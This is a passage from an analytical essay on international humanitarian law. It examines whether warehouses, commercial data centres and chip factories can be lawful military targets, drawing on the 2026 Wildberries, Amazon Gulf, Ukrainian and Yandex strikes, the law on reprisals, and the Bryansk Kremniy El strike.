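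The drafting history of the Protocol helps both sides. In 1972 the Red Cross proposed covering objects that "contribute effectively and directly to the military effort of the adversary". States removed "directly", which favours the American reading, but they also replaced "military effort" with "military action", which the Red Cross's commentary treats as narrower. The negotiators rejected "direct", "immediate" and "substantial" before agreeing on a "definite" military advantage. Their rapporteur later said he was not very clear why they had chosen those words.

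King concluded that the treaty's text tends to weigh against the US position, but that state practice tends to support it. His conclusion about state practice is doubtful. Of the 35 national military manuals he reviewed, only two, one of them American, included war-sustaining objects as lawful targets. He also relied heavily on NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, when most members had joined the Protocol and the alliance bombed bridges, refineries and power plants. But the bridges carried Yugoslav troops and the refineries made their fuel, so the campaign does not show that NATO's members thought producing revenue for the war was enough to make something a lawful target.

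### Why most lawyers reject it

Michael Schmitt, a law professor who sat on the International Law Association's study group, set out the majority's reply in Just Security in July 2026. Almost every productive activity in a country at war helps pay for the war, so a test based on revenue would exclude very little. The gain is also uncertain, because money from a plant must pass through markets, national budgets and procurement decisions before it buys a weapon. And an economic loss is not a military advantage, even if it might push the enemy to negotiate.

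A 2005 ruling on the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia is an awkward precedent for the majority. Ethiopian jets had bombed a power plant near the Eritrean port of Massawa in May 2000. The claims commission held that the plant was a military objective, and added that few military advantages are more evident than "effective pressure to end an armed conflict". Schmitt thinks that remark blurred the law. But the commission did not hold that economic pressure turns a civilian object into a target. It was discussing economic losses from attacks "against military objectives", and it had already found that power stations usually qualify as military objectives because wartime communications, transport and industry need them.

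Some people who think the United States is right about the law still warn that the doctrine needs further limits. King wrote that, without them, it would expose cotton farms, toy factories, stock exchanges and microchip factories to attack whenever some of their revenue reached a government at war. He wanted states to write limits into their own policies, such as a rule that the attacker must trace the revenue from the object to the enemy's treasury and from there to a military purpose. Goodman suggested asking whether the enemy could easily replace the lost income. Sandesh Sivakumaran would confine the cotton precedent to a "great staple" that provides a government's principal means of carrying on a war.

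Goodman also raised a separate difficulty with proportionality. An attacker may weigh civilian harm only against a "concrete and direct" military advantage. Bombing an oil well to cut an army's pay next month may bring a definite advantage, but it is hard to call that advantage direct. Taken literally, the rule could leave the attacker with no military advantage to count, so the expected death of a single civilian might make the strike unlawful. Goodman doubted that states have ever applied the rule so strictly. The problem is smaller where nobody lives or works near the target, but that is seldom true of a chip factory or a warehouse.

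America's enemies can also use the doctrine. The United States charged Ahmed al-Darbi, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, over an attack on a French oil tanker. The law it charged him under defines military objectives to include war-sustaining ones, and Goodman saw an arguable tension between the charge and that definition.

### The Wildberries campaign

Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, handles over half of the country's online orders. On the night of 17 July 2026, Ukrainian drones hit its warehouses at Elektrostal, near Moscow, and Kotovsk, in the Tambov region, killing eight employees and injuring more than 70. By mid-August Ukraine had hit more than twenty of the company's sites, including one in Yekaterinburg, about 1,700 kilometres from the border, and at least seven more people had died. By 5 August the company had lost an estimated 17 to 22 per cent of its warehouse space.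 The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (2026), by the lawyer Davit Khachatryan, reports that analysts put the losses of traders who sell through Wildberries at 215 to 280 billion roubles.

Those traders had little protection. The warehouses reportedly had no insurance against such attacks, and Wildberries had reportedly changed some contracts eleven days before the first one to limit its liability for drone strikes (Chatham House, *Will Ukraine's Wildberries attacks force Putin to the negotiating table?*, 2026). The company's owner later promised compensation, starting with an estimated 88,000 of the smallest sellers.

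President Volodymyr Zelensky said the warehouses supplied "sanctioned components for drone production and navigation equipment". If that was true, Ukraine did not need the war-sustaining doctrine. Schmitt reasoned that a warehouse regularly passing drone parts to the Russian military would be a military objective, as long as destroying it also offered a definite military advantage, but that a warehouse full of ordinary electronics that a soldier might order one day would not be.

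Wildberries is a marketplace where outside traders sell goods, including drone parts and body armour, to anyone. Meduza's *A legitimate target or a war crime?* quoted an anonymous lawyer who thought such sales were not enough to make the warehouses legitimate targets without knowledge that the goods would go to military use. Khachatryan adds that Ukraine has never alleged that the Russian state buys supplies through these warehouses.

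Ukrainian officials also gave reasons unrelated to drone parts. Zelensky called the strikes part of a campaign of "long-range sanctions". Ukrainian analysts close to the campaign said it also aimed to hurt the Russian economy and, through it, the budget that pays for the war. A senior Ukrainian official told the *Financial Times* that the strikes were retaliation for Russian attacks on Nova Poshta, a Ukrainian parcel company that says more than 400 of its branches and terminals have been damaged or destroyed. Retaliation is not a legal defence here, because the Protocol also bans reprisals against civilian objects.

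Khachatryan argues mainly that Ukraine seems to have targeted a company, whereas the legal test applies to buildings. Lawyers may sometimes assess the parts of an air-defence network together, because the parts do one military job. But what unites the Wildberries warehouses, he writes, "is a shareholder", and ownership is not part of the test. He sees further evidence that the company was the target in a cyber operation on 10 and 11 August, when Ukrainian military intelligence disrupted the retailer's payments and customer service. The operation was too mild to count legally as an attack, but nobody could connect a call centre to drone components.

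Ukraine may have evidence about particular sites that it has not published. Khachatryan accepts that a series of verified cases can support an inference about the next warehouse. But Wildberries has roughly 200 large facilities, and the larger the network, the more evidence an attacker needs to generalise from a few sites.

The "sanctions" label adds to the confusion. Poland sanctioned Wildberries in 2022, calling it Russia's largest taxpayer, and in July 2026 the European Union sanctioned the retailer's banking arm for its contribution to the Russian budget. A government can reasonably refuse to trade with a company because it pays taxes to an aggressor. Justifying the bombing of its warehouses on the same grounds requires the broadest form of the war-sustaining doctrine, without the limits that Biggerstaff and King attach to it.

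### Iran's list of technology companies

Iran had already threatened whole companies in March 2026, ten days after its drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. On 11 March the Tasnim news agency, which is close to the Iranian state, published a list of about 30 sites linked to Google, Microsoft, Palantir, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle under the heading "enemy technology infrastructure". According to the digital rights group SMEX, Tasnim justified this by saying that American companies that had supplied technology to the Israeli military were legitimate targets. On 31 March, according to an analysis by a Georgia Tech researcher, state media announced that Iran would target American companies, naming those six as well as Apple, Meta, Intel, HP, Cisco and Dell.

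Iran's stated reason was in one way stronger than a war-sustaining argument, because a firm that sells computers to an army is closer to the fighting than one that only pays taxes. But the firm's contribution to the fighting comes from particular factories, server halls and workshops. Nvidia does not manufacture its AI chips, so destroying one of its sales offices would not stop production or disable the chips it had already sold. Intel does own factories, but an attacker would have to ask what each one makes and for whom.

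León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that legality depends on whether "the specific facility, at the specific moment" is serving military operations. Neither list, as reported, included evidence of that. The Georgia Tech researcher suspected that Iran's strikes on data centres in the Emirates were partly meant to shake the world economy. Under both the American manual and the majority view, an attacker cannot count that effect as a military advantage.

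Khachatryan warned that any state could copy Ukraine's sanctions argument, because every modern war produces public lists of companies with an official explanation of how each one helps the enemy. The public notices of Amazon's Pentagon contracts could be used the same way, though they do not identify specific buildings.

### Chips, cloud revenue and AI

Goodman, King and Biggerstaff phrase their limits differently. An attacker who accepted all of them would have to establish four links:

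1. The object earns money.
2. The enemy's government or forces receive an identifiable part of that money.
3. They spend that part on the fighting.
4. Losing it would reduce that spending during the war, because they could not easily replace it.

Confederate cotton comes close to meeting all four, and so does the Islamic State's oil.

Chip exports meet the first condition. Taiwan is the hardest case, because chips are its largest export and TSMC makes most of the world's advanced ones. In a war with Taiwan, an attacker could call them the island's "great staple". But TSMC's money belongs to a company, and the government receives only part of it, as tax, into a budget that also funds hospitals and schools. The argument therefore fails under King's proposed rule, since nobody can tell whether a given sum pays for weapons or for public services. The last link is also weak, because chips already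 in production would keep shipping for months after a fab stopped, tax revenue would fall later, and the government could borrow in the meantime.

The answer would change if the government seized TSMC's export receipts and paid its arms suppliers with them, as the Confederacy did with cotton. Goodman also records an intermediate case, the Afghan drug trade that funded the Taliban, which NATO agreed to attack in 2008 despite some members' objections. Schmitt found the link "especially attenuated", because the Taliban only profited from people who grew or smuggled the drugs. A government that taxes a chip company is in much the same position.

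Cloud revenue is an even weaker case, because the Pentagon pays Amazon or Microsoft for cloud services. Destroying that business would save the Pentagon money while depriving it of a service, which may well be a reason to attack a particular building. The revenue helps fund the American government only through the tax that cloud companies pay on all their profits, and a data centre in the Emirates adds very little to the American budget.

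On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data centre belonging to Iran's state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran, according to press reports that the Georgia Tech researcher cites. If a bank uses its servers to pay soldiers, the argument for burning the Islamic State's cash seems to apply. But unlike burned banknotes, a bank's records can be restored if it has a copy elsewhere. The military advantage of such a strike therefore depends on how good the backups are, which the attacker may not know.

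The broadest argument is that AI makes firms across the economy more productive, which raises output and tax revenue and leaves the state with more to spend on war. Biggerstaff rejects this reasoning for oil, and holds that an object does not become a target merely by adding to the enemy's overall resources. On that reading, the American doctrine does not cover AI merely because it benefits the economy in general.

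Electricity gives an attacker a better analogy. Power stations also support civilian and military activity at once, yet the manual includes them among its examples, and the Eritrea commission thought they usually qualify as military objectives. As arms makers, railways and military suppliers come to rely on AI, data centres could become comparable to power stations. The commission reasoned that wartime communications, transport and industry need electricity, so an attacker would have to show that they also need the computing done in a particular building and could not quickly move it to another region. This argument would depend on what the building does, so its earnings would no longer matter.

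## The case for judging each data centre by its present use

Most specialists in the law of armed conflict would set a company's earnings aside and ask what work a particular building does for the enemy's forces. On this present-use position, an army may attack a data centre that is running the enemy's targeting software. It may not attack the one across the road that hosts a supermarket's website, even if the same firm owns both. The March 2026 analysis of the Amazon strikes in Just Security applies the position step by step. An attacker who followed it would need answers to these questions before launching anything:

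1. What is the building doing for the enemy's forces now? (Expected future use can count too, though it matters more for chip factories.)
2. What would those forces lose if the building went out of action?
3. How sure is the attacker about both answers?

### What the building does and what its loss would change

Some kinds of work clearly contribute to military action. Just Security lists storing and processing intelligence, supporting the planning of operations, and running military AI. A centre clearly does not contribute if it holds only the personnel files of civilian employees with no military role, such as the park rangers who work for the US Army Corps of Engineers. Storing an army's payroll or spare-parts catalogue is a less clear case, but much of this work would probably count because the threshold is fairly low. The contribution must still be "actual and discernible", in the words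 of a Harvard manual on air and missile warfare, so it is not enough that the servers could do military work.

If a commercial data centre is a military objective, it is nearly always because of how its servers are used. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* divides a data centre into its buildings and support systems, its servers and network equipment, and its data and applications. It describes the buildings and support systems as unlikely to be military objectives by nature unless they form an integral part of military infrastructure. Under the prevailing view, as the International Law Association's study group described it, the whole object becomes a target once an attacker can show military use.

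The second question, whether an attack would give a definite military advantage, is usually harder, and according to Just Security it matters most in practice. The Red Cross's commentary on the Protocol rules out attacks that offer only "potential or indeterminate advantages". The American manual requires a "concrete and perceptible" advantage, though not an immediate one. Cloud customers often keep copies of their data in several places, so losing one building may affect them very little. Just Security argues that destroying one copy still gives a definite advantage, but a small one, which can justify only a little civilian harm.

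That answer is open to doubt, because if replication works as Amazon designed it, a second availability zone takes over and the army's work continues. An attacker who expects this can hardly call even a small advantage definite. The reasoning is sounder where the attacker can destroy all the copies, or where the enemy is short of processors. Files are easy to copy to another city, but it is hard to find several thousand free AI chips in the middle of a war. A site that runs military AI is therefore a more valuable target than one that stores military files, and Just Security also expects damage to advanced AI processors to offer a considerable advantage.

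An attacker has to be sure about the particular building, not just about the enemy. Suppose an army uses one of a city's ten data centres and its opponent does not know which. The opponent can be certain that military computing goes on in the city, but if it strikes one building, it has only a one in ten chance of hitting the right one. If it strikes all ten, it attacks nine civilian objects. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Galić case, which concerned the siege of Sarajevo, that an attack launched without enough certainty can be unlawful as an indiscriminate attack.

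An attacker with good answers to every question still has to take precautions and weigh the harm to the building's civilian customers.

### Contracts, old training runs and the location of data

Amazon's contract with the Pentagon is public, but an attacker cannot learn from it which buildings do the military work. Just Security says the building itself must be in the service of the armed forces, regardless of the contractual relationship.

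Its analysis traces one such connection. Amazon is the main cloud provider for Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI developer Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but said that the armed forces would keep using its Claude models for up to six months. Reports suggest that they used Claude Code during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, so they presumably relied on Amazon data centres. Each step is plausible, but together they do not identify any particular data centre.

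Lacking a military contract does not protect a data centre either. If an officer plans operations on an ordinary commercial account, the servers running that account contribute to military action.

Having trained a military model in the past does not make a data centre a target, because the attacker would gain nothing by destroying it. Training adjusts an AI model's numerical settings using huge amounts of data, often for weeks and on thousands of chips. It produces a set of files that an army can copy to other machines, so burning down the building would not remove the model from the field. Just Security treats a site as a target if it is still training or updating a military model, or if the army plans to use it that way, but not merely because it trained the model before deployment. The same reasoning applies to a shipyard that has delivered its last destroyer and now builds ferries.

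Rules on where data may go also give an attacker some information. Because American contractors normally have to keep the military's data inside the United States, a commercial data centre in Dubai is an unlikely home for American military files, and Just Security expects officials to be especially reluctant to keep classified ones there. Other armies have other rules. Israel's forces reportedly used Microsoft servers in the Netherlands to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls and to run one of OpenAI's language models. In the autumn of 2025 Microsoft cut off the Israeli intelligence unit concerned, Unit 8200. An enemy that had correctly identified those servers in the summer might have found no Israeli intelligence on them by the winter. (It would also have faced a separate legal question about using force in the Netherlands, which was not at war.)

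Armies, however, like to have computing close to the fighting, or on the weapon itself, because data takes time to travel. Just Security considers this delay, called latency, the main obstacle to using AI in operations where seconds matter. If any army did use the Gulf data centres, it more likely used them to run AI than to store data, according to Just Security.

This inference is weaker than it may appear. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, and Dubai is roughly 11,000 kilometres from the data centres of northern Virginia, so a round trip takes a little over a tenth of a second. A planner who asks software for a list of targets would not notice the delay. The delay would matter for a drone that steers itself, but its computer has to be on board or very near because the enemy will try to jam its radio link. The best reason to rent servers in the region is probably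 the volume of data, since hours of surveillance video are awkward to send across an ocean. Military use of a Gulf data centre is therefore possible, but an attacker would need much more evidence before concluding that a particular building is used this way.

### How an attacker could find out

The obvious objection to the present-use position is that nobody can follow it. In the 1940s, reconnaissance crews could photograph a steelworks and count the wagons leaving it, but data centres look much alike from the air, whatever their customers are doing. Tenants often encrypt their work, so even the cloud company may not know what it is hosting, and software can move a job from one building to another in minutes. In practice, the position may therefore come close to a ban on attacking commercial data centres, and an army could shelter its computing among civilian customers.

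The complaint is partly valid, but attackers have ways of learning what a site does. They intercept signals, recruit employees, and examine captured equipment to see which servers it contacts. They can also break into the site's network, which might make a missile strike unnecessary. The Georgia Tech researcher recalls that Ukrainian hackers destroyed data in a Russian data centre with military links. The legal status of this method is also unsettled because, according to CCDCOE, lawyers disagree about whether an operation that only manipulates data counts as an "attack".

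If none of this produces an answer, the attacker must presume that the data centre is civilian and hold back. This favours secretive defenders, which is uncomfortable. But the opposite presumption would let armies bomb nearly every server hall, because they can see into so few. The defender also has a duty to keep military work away from civilians where feasible, and it breaks that duty if it uses them as cover.

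### Amazon in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian Shahed 136 drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. The strikes started fires and cut the power, and the firefighting did further damage. A third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes all three as targets and the attack as the first documented case of a military deliberately striking commercial data centres. Just Security was more cautious about Bahrain, where reports suggested a drone had landed near the site and might have been aimed at something else.

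Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power, according to The Intercept. People in the Emirates could not use banking and food-delivery apps that ran on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon urged its customers to back up their data in other regions. The Emirati sites were still not working normally on 11 March. The Georgia Tech researcher cites a *Financial Times* report that another drone hit an Amazon data centre in Bahrain on 1 April, and a claim by Iranian state media of an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai the next day.

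Neither the Emirates nor Bahrain had joined the American and Israeli attack. But on 28 February Iran fired hundreds of drones and missiles at countries in the region, and not all of them at American bases. In Just Security's view, that began an armed conflict between Iran and each of the two Gulf states, so the law of armed conflict covered the strikes on Amazon's data centres. On that view, work for Emirati or Bahraini forces, as well as for American or Israeli ones, could have made the sites lawful targets.

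Iran did not point to any present military use of the data centres it attacked. Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the sites to find out what the sites were doing for the enemy's armed forces and intelligence services. An attacker has to establish that before it fires, so the stated aim amounts to an admission that Iran did not know. The aim also makes little practical sense, because a burnt server does not reveal who was renting it. At most, Iran could have watched for some American system to falter afterwards, and Just Security found no public information on whether the attacks had affected American operations.

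Iran had a better argument, which was that Amazon's servers may have supported the American bombing. American forces reportedly used AI-assisted systems to identify, locate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, an article for the Geneva-based foundation ICT4Peace, discusses that operation alongside the drone strikes and argues that a commercial data centre supporting military AI may qualify as a military objective in some circumstances. An Iranian commander who knew about the Pentagon's contract with Amazon and the speed of the bombing had real grounds to suspect that Amazon's servers were involved. But Amazon has data centres on several continents, and the American rule on data location made the Emirati buildings some of the less likely ones to have been used.

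Just Security concluded that the strikes broke the ban on attacking civilian objects if no armed force was using the sites and none was almost certain to use them later. No public evidence of such use has appeared, and on that basis the strikes were unlawful. Proof might still emerge that, for example, an Emirati unit ran its air-defence software in one of the buildings. Even then, Iran would have to justify attacking a presumptively civilian site without knowing about that use.

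### The Ukrainian data centres

From late September 2026 Russian forces struck a series of Ukrainian data centres and telecommunications sites. Moscow claimed that the data centres were supporting Ukraine's armed forces, which is the right kind of reason because it concerns their present use. In *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, an article for the cybersecurity news site The Record, Antoniuk (2026) counted at least six damaged data centres, including sites operated by MiroHost, Parkovy, Data Group, Utels and Pautina. The strikes also damaged infrastructure belonging to Kyivstar and Ukrtelecom, two of the country's main telecommunications companies. According to Ukrainian officials, one strike on 23 September disrupted fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data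 centers a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026) reports that by 8 October Russian forces had damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight companies.

Military use is more plausible in Ukraine than in the Gulf, because Ukraine is fighting on its own territory and its headquarters, drone units and supply depots need networks and servers close by. The case is strongest for telephone and internet carriers, whose lines both soldiers and civilians use. The Red Cross's 1956 list of military objectives included telephone exchanges "of fundamental military importance". A company that rents out web servers is less directly connected to the fighting, and an attacker would need to know what its customers were running.

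The Ukrainian state's most important systems may also not have been in those buildings. Ukraine moved critical government and banking work abroad in 2022, according to *Data centre warfare* (2026), a study by DIESL, a digital economy laboratory with links to Aalto University and Oxford. The army may still have kept systems at home for speed, and some of the work may have returned since. But wherever the army had a working copy in another country, destroying the one in Kyiv would at most have delayed it, so Russia could expect less advantage from the attack.

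Moscow's claim, as reported, was about Ukrainian data centres in general, but the law required Russia to have evidence for each building it struck. Russia struck eight companies' sites within about two weeks, which looks more like working through a category of targets than acting on separate intelligence about each one. Russia may still have had that intelligence. Russian hackers spent months inside Kyivstar's systems before crippling the company in December 2023, so Russia's services have shown they can get a close look at Ukrainian networks.

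Russia's defence ministry undermined its own case when it called the strikes "a forced digital detox". The phrase describes an effect on the public, who lost their internet connections, and Russia is not allowed to count that effect as a military advantage. The remark is poor evidence of what a commander intended, though, because it was a taunt from a press office.

Russia has not shown that its strikes were lawful, though some may have been. An attacker has no general duty to publish its intelligence, and its silence does not prove that it had none. But each of these buildings was presumed to be civilian, and a general assertion does not rebut that presumption.

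### Yandex

Ukraine answered in October. Yandex, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes as sometimes called Russia's Google, has six large data centres in Russia, and Ukrainian drones hit three of them within four days:

| Date | Site | Effect | AI supercomputers reported there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night of 7–8 October | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Fire, complete shutdown | Two of Yandex's three |
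| 9 October | Kaluga | Partial damage | None reported |
| 11 October | Vladimir | Complete shutdown | One, called Galushkin |

Antoniuk reported that the sites had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts. If the reports are right, Sasovo and Vladimir together housed all three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train AI models. Yandex has not disclosed whether the drones damaged any of them. On the evening of 8 October, it still did not know whether it could restore the equipment at Sasovo. According to DIESL, drones also struck a facility that the state-controlled bank Sberbank uses.

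The outages disrupted email, taxi bookings, food orders and payments, and the Alice voice assistant stopped working in some homes. Meduza lists disruptions at Russian Railways, the bank T-Bank, the phone company MegaFon and the classified-advertising site Avito. DIESL also lists airport websites and glucose monitors. Yandex Cloud had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026, but the company has not said how many the strikes affected. It advised customers not to rely only on switching between parts of its cloud, and reached agreements with three competitors to help customers move their data. It also rewrote its terms of service to exclude liability for drone strikes.

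That advice matters for judging military advantage, because a cloud that can survive losing one building may not survive losing three. If the Russian army did rely on Yandex, the strikes could have hurt the army.

President Zelensky has not claimed that the Yandex data centre served the military. His reported remarks about it refer only to earlier Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. "We always respond in kind," he told reporters, adding that he could not give all the details. By contrast, he alleged in July that Wildberries warehouses handled parts for drones.

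Ukraine could try to base a case on the supercomputers. If one of them was training or updating software for Russian drones in October, the building that housed it was probably a military objective, but it was not if the machine had trained such software a year earlier and had since been returned to use for Alice. The reports establish only that the machines train AI models, which have many commercial uses at Yandex. Ukraine would need a different explanation for Kaluga, where no one has reported a supercomputer.

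Ukraine also cannot rely on a general claim that the Russian state runs on Yandex. DIESL found that only about 5 per cent of Russian public-sector web domains appear to depend on it directly. A survey of public domains is unlikely to capture military systems, but the finding still does not support the claim.

As with Wildberries, Ukraine seems to have chosen a company and then its buildings. But Ukraine has one argument here that it lacked for the warehouses. Khachatryan's Lieber Institute article makes an allowance for systems whose parts do one military job, which could fit Yandex better because its data centres run a common cloud and take over one another's work. Proof that the Russian army used that cloud would therefore go further towards justifying an attack on several sites. Without that proof, the connection between the sites is commercial.

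At the end of the month, international law professors Marko Milanovic and Michael Schmitt examined four legal questions raised by the Russian and Ukrainian attacks (*Data Centers as Military Objectives*, 2026). According to Коледа (Koleda, 2026), in *ВСУ нарушают международное право ударами по дата-центрам России*, an article for the partisan Russian outlet ANNA News, they hold that Ukraine's strikes may conflict with international humanitarian law because Ukraine has not confirmed that the sites served military purposes.

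That account's headline claim, that Ukraine's forces are violating international law, is stronger than the "may" in the text beneath it. Koleda also had an obvious reason to highlight Ukraine's half of an article about both countries' justifications. But the conclusion is what one would expect from the present-use position. The same standard applies to Russia, so if the lack of evidence about Yandex counts against Ukraine, a bare assertion about MiroHost or Parkovy does not help Russia.

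### Reprisals

Zelensky's explanation is close to the reprisal argument that Spaight used to defend British bombing. Governments once relied heavily on reprisals to make an enemy stop its violations, since no court or police force was likely to enforce the rules during a war. Custom sets strict conditions for reprisals. The enemy must have broken the law first, and the aim must be to make it comply, not revenge for its own sake. The state must warn the enemy and try other remedies first, take the decision at a high level, keep the response in proportion, and stop as soon as the enemy complies.

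The 1977 Protocol removed most of this. Article 52(1) forbids making civilian objects the object of attack "or of reprisals", as Schmitt pointed out in Just Security in July 2026. Russia and Ukraine are both parties, as the Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1989 and Ukraine in 1990, neither with a reservation like Britain's. Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centres therefore gave Ukraine no right to attack civilian data centres in return, even if every Russian strike was a war crime.

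A retaliatory motive does not make a strike unlawful. A state that hits a military objective is not carrying out a reprisal, however angry its leaders are. If the Vladimir data centre was working for the Russian army and Ukraine knew it, Zelensky's talk of responding in kind would be legally irrelevant. His words matter because Ukraine has offered no other justification for these strikes, and the treaty does not accept this one.

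The position is less clear for countries outside the Protocol, including Iran, Israel and the United States. A 2000 judgment of the Yugoslavia tribunal treated the ban on reprisals against civilians as binding on everyone, but the Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law found it difficult to conclude that such a rule had yet settled for the conduct of hostilities. Iran could therefore at least argue that its strikes on Amazon, which The Intercept describes as retaliation for the American and Israeli war, were lawful reprisals. But a reprisal must respond to a breach of the rules on how wars are fought, so a claim that the war itself was illegal would not justify one. It must also be directed at the state that committed the breach. Iran's complaint was against the United States and Israel, but the buildings it hit were in the Emirates, and Amazon's nationality does not change that.

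There is a serious argument for keeping reprisals, because a state that obeys the rules while its enemy does not may lose the means of making the enemy stop. Ukraine's case is sympathetic, as Russia had hit data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies by the day of the first Yandex strike. If the threat of losing Yandex persuaded Moscow to leave Ukrainian servers alone, fewer civilians might suffer overall.

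The argument is weak because both sides can always make it. In 2022 President Putin defended Russia's attacks on the Ukrainian power grid by asking "who started it?" and citing the explosion on the Crimean Bridge. The Lieber Institute's *Reprisals in International Humanitarian Law* (2023), which quotes him, treats the attacks on the grid as unlawful and the claim that they were justified revenge as false. Ukrainians and Russians will not agree on who broke the rules first, and no one has the authority to decide it for them while the war goes on. Reprisals also harm people who had no say in where Russia aimed its missiles, such as the Yandex customers whose glucose monitors stopped working.

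## Chip factories and the question of military capacity

An attacker can ask what a data centre is doing for the enemy today, though the answer may be hard to get. That question is less useful for a chip factory, because its chips go into use months later, often with a customer the factory never dealt with. Arguments about chip factories are therefore mostly about future use. Some lawyers want good evidence that the enemy's forces will use a plant's output, while others give more weight to what the plant could supply. If capacity alone were enough to make a factory a lawful target, the law would come very close to allowing total war, since a government at war can turn almost any factory to an army's needs.

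### The purpose test

Under Additional Protocol I, an object can be a lawful target because of its "purpose", meaning its intended future use, as well as its present use. In August 2026 Britain said it would help Ukraine build Storm Shadow cruise missiles on Ukrainian soil. Hours later the Kremlin announced that Russian forces were already looking for the production sites, according to Meduza's *Britain said it will help Kyiv build Storm Shadow missiles in Ukraine* (2026). A building that Ukraine has set aside for this work could be a lawful target before production begins, though Russia would first have to identify it.

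The power plant near Massawa that Ethiopia bombed in 2000 was a similar case. Eritrea was still building it, and the claims commission treated the plant as a military objective because it was going to supply a major port and naval base.

*The Conduct of Hostilities and International Humanitarian Law* (2017), the final report of an International Law Association study group, gives the fullest account of how sure an attacker must be that the enemy will use an object for military action. It calls for "reasonable certainty", based on clear indications of that future use, for example that the enemy has decided on it but not yet acted. The information must be objective and concern a specific object, not a class of objects. It must satisfy a reasonable commander who has considered all the available sources, but it need not amount to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

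The group illustrated this with the Falklands War of 1982, when a British government order allowed ministers to requisition merchant ships to carry troops and stores. The group reasoned that if the order was general, it did not make the whole merchant fleet a target, because Argentina would first have had to work out which ships Britain was going to take. The Pentagon's cloud contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle resembles that order. An enemy can infer from it that some of those companies' data centres will do military work, but not which ones.

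Lawyers do not always classify factories the same way. *Purposes and Basic Principles of the Law of War*, a US Army training text, uses a factory making ball bearings for the military as an example of a target by purpose. Most lawyers would call that present use, because the factory already supplies the army. The Harvard manual on air and missile warfare counts arms factories as military by nature, and most of its drafters thought ordinary factories could also become military by nature in some circumstances. The study group unanimously rejected this view of ordinary factories and said such factories should come under "use". The label matters when circumstances change. A warship is military by nature and remains a target even when idle, but a components factory that loses its last military order becomes a civilian object again, unless there is good evidence that more orders are coming.

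### Alcala and Nasu on latent potential

Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at West Point, interpret the purpose test more broadly. In their July 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, they argue that states have long treated certain kinds of civilian infrastructure, such as oil refineries, as military objectives because of their design or latent military potential.

They apply the same reasoning to data centres, which they think may qualify even when no armed force is using them. Ownership of the equipment, or a contract for its military use, can be enough to show what the enemy intends. Privately owned servers could also qualify if they have the specific capabilities an army would want. For instance, an attacker might judge that a very powerful computer gives the enemy reserve computing power for simulating battles as they happen.

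Alcala and Nasu do not discuss chip factories, but the 3D printers they discuss raise a similar problem. A printer that makes artificial limbs can make fighter jet parts once somebody loads a different file. A foundry can also make whatever design a customer sends, but each new design needs its own set of masks, the stencils that print a circuit onto silicon, and then months of production and testing. A finished AI chip needs no conversion, because the same processor can rank advertisements or sort drone footage. If latent military potential were enough to make something a target, every AI chip and every plant that makes them would be open to attack.

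They write that a very capable computer may not be a military objective if the enemy has several alternatives, because destroying it would then bring no definite advantage. They also warn that identifying a type of infrastructure as useful to an army does not create a presumption that an attacker may strike it. The commander must still assess the particular object in good faith.

Schmitt took a stricter view in Just Security the same month. He wrote that evidence of intended military use must be reliable, which rules out worst-case assumptions and "mere capacity for conversion to military use". He thought the number of lawful targets would be astronomical if the possibility of military use were enough.

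The two sides may disagree less about contracts than they appear to. Alcala and Nasu refer to a contract for the military use of the equipment itself, and a contract covering identified servers could meet the study group's conditions. Their main disagreement is about computing power. Alcala and Nasu illustrate the military value of powerful computers with El Capitan, one of the world's fastest, which the United States uses to simulate nuclear weapons. But because El Capitan does this work in a government weapons laboratory, an attacker would have good grounds for calling it a military objective even if it were slow. The example therefore does not show that speed can make a commercial machine a military objective.

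The refinery precedent has a similar weakness. An army at war burns huge quantities of fuel every day, so an attacker who bombs one of the enemy's few refineries can be fairly confident that enemy forces will run short. The attacker can infer military use from the type of plant, which is not possible with a factory whose chips go mainly into phones.

### The Bryansk strike

The Kremniy El plant in the Russian city of Bryansk is an easier case because it was already supplying the armed forces. On 10 March 2026, Ukraine hit it with British-made Storm Shadow missiles. OSW (2026), a Warsaw think tank, described the plant as a supplier of integrated circuits for Russian missiles.

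Most of Kremniy El's products went to the Russian defence ministry, The Moscow Times (2026) reported, citing Russian media. They included parts for Pantsir and S-500 air-defence systems and Kalibr cruise missiles. In *Ukraine used Storm Shadow to strike Russia's most irreplaceable weapons factory*, an opinion article for the Kyiv Independent, Tsybulska called the plant the ministry's second-largest source of microelectronics, with more than 1,700 employees. Its circuits were crude by commercial standards, with features of about 500 nanometres, which was normal in the mid-1990s. But missiles need chips that survive heat and vibration, and have little use for processors that can run language models.

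The pro-Kremlin outlet Mash reported that the plant made chips for mobile devices, according to The Insider, while Ukraine's General Staff said the plant made components for weapons such as the Iskander missile. Both could be true, but sales to the defence ministry would decide the legal question even if the plant also supplied phone makers.

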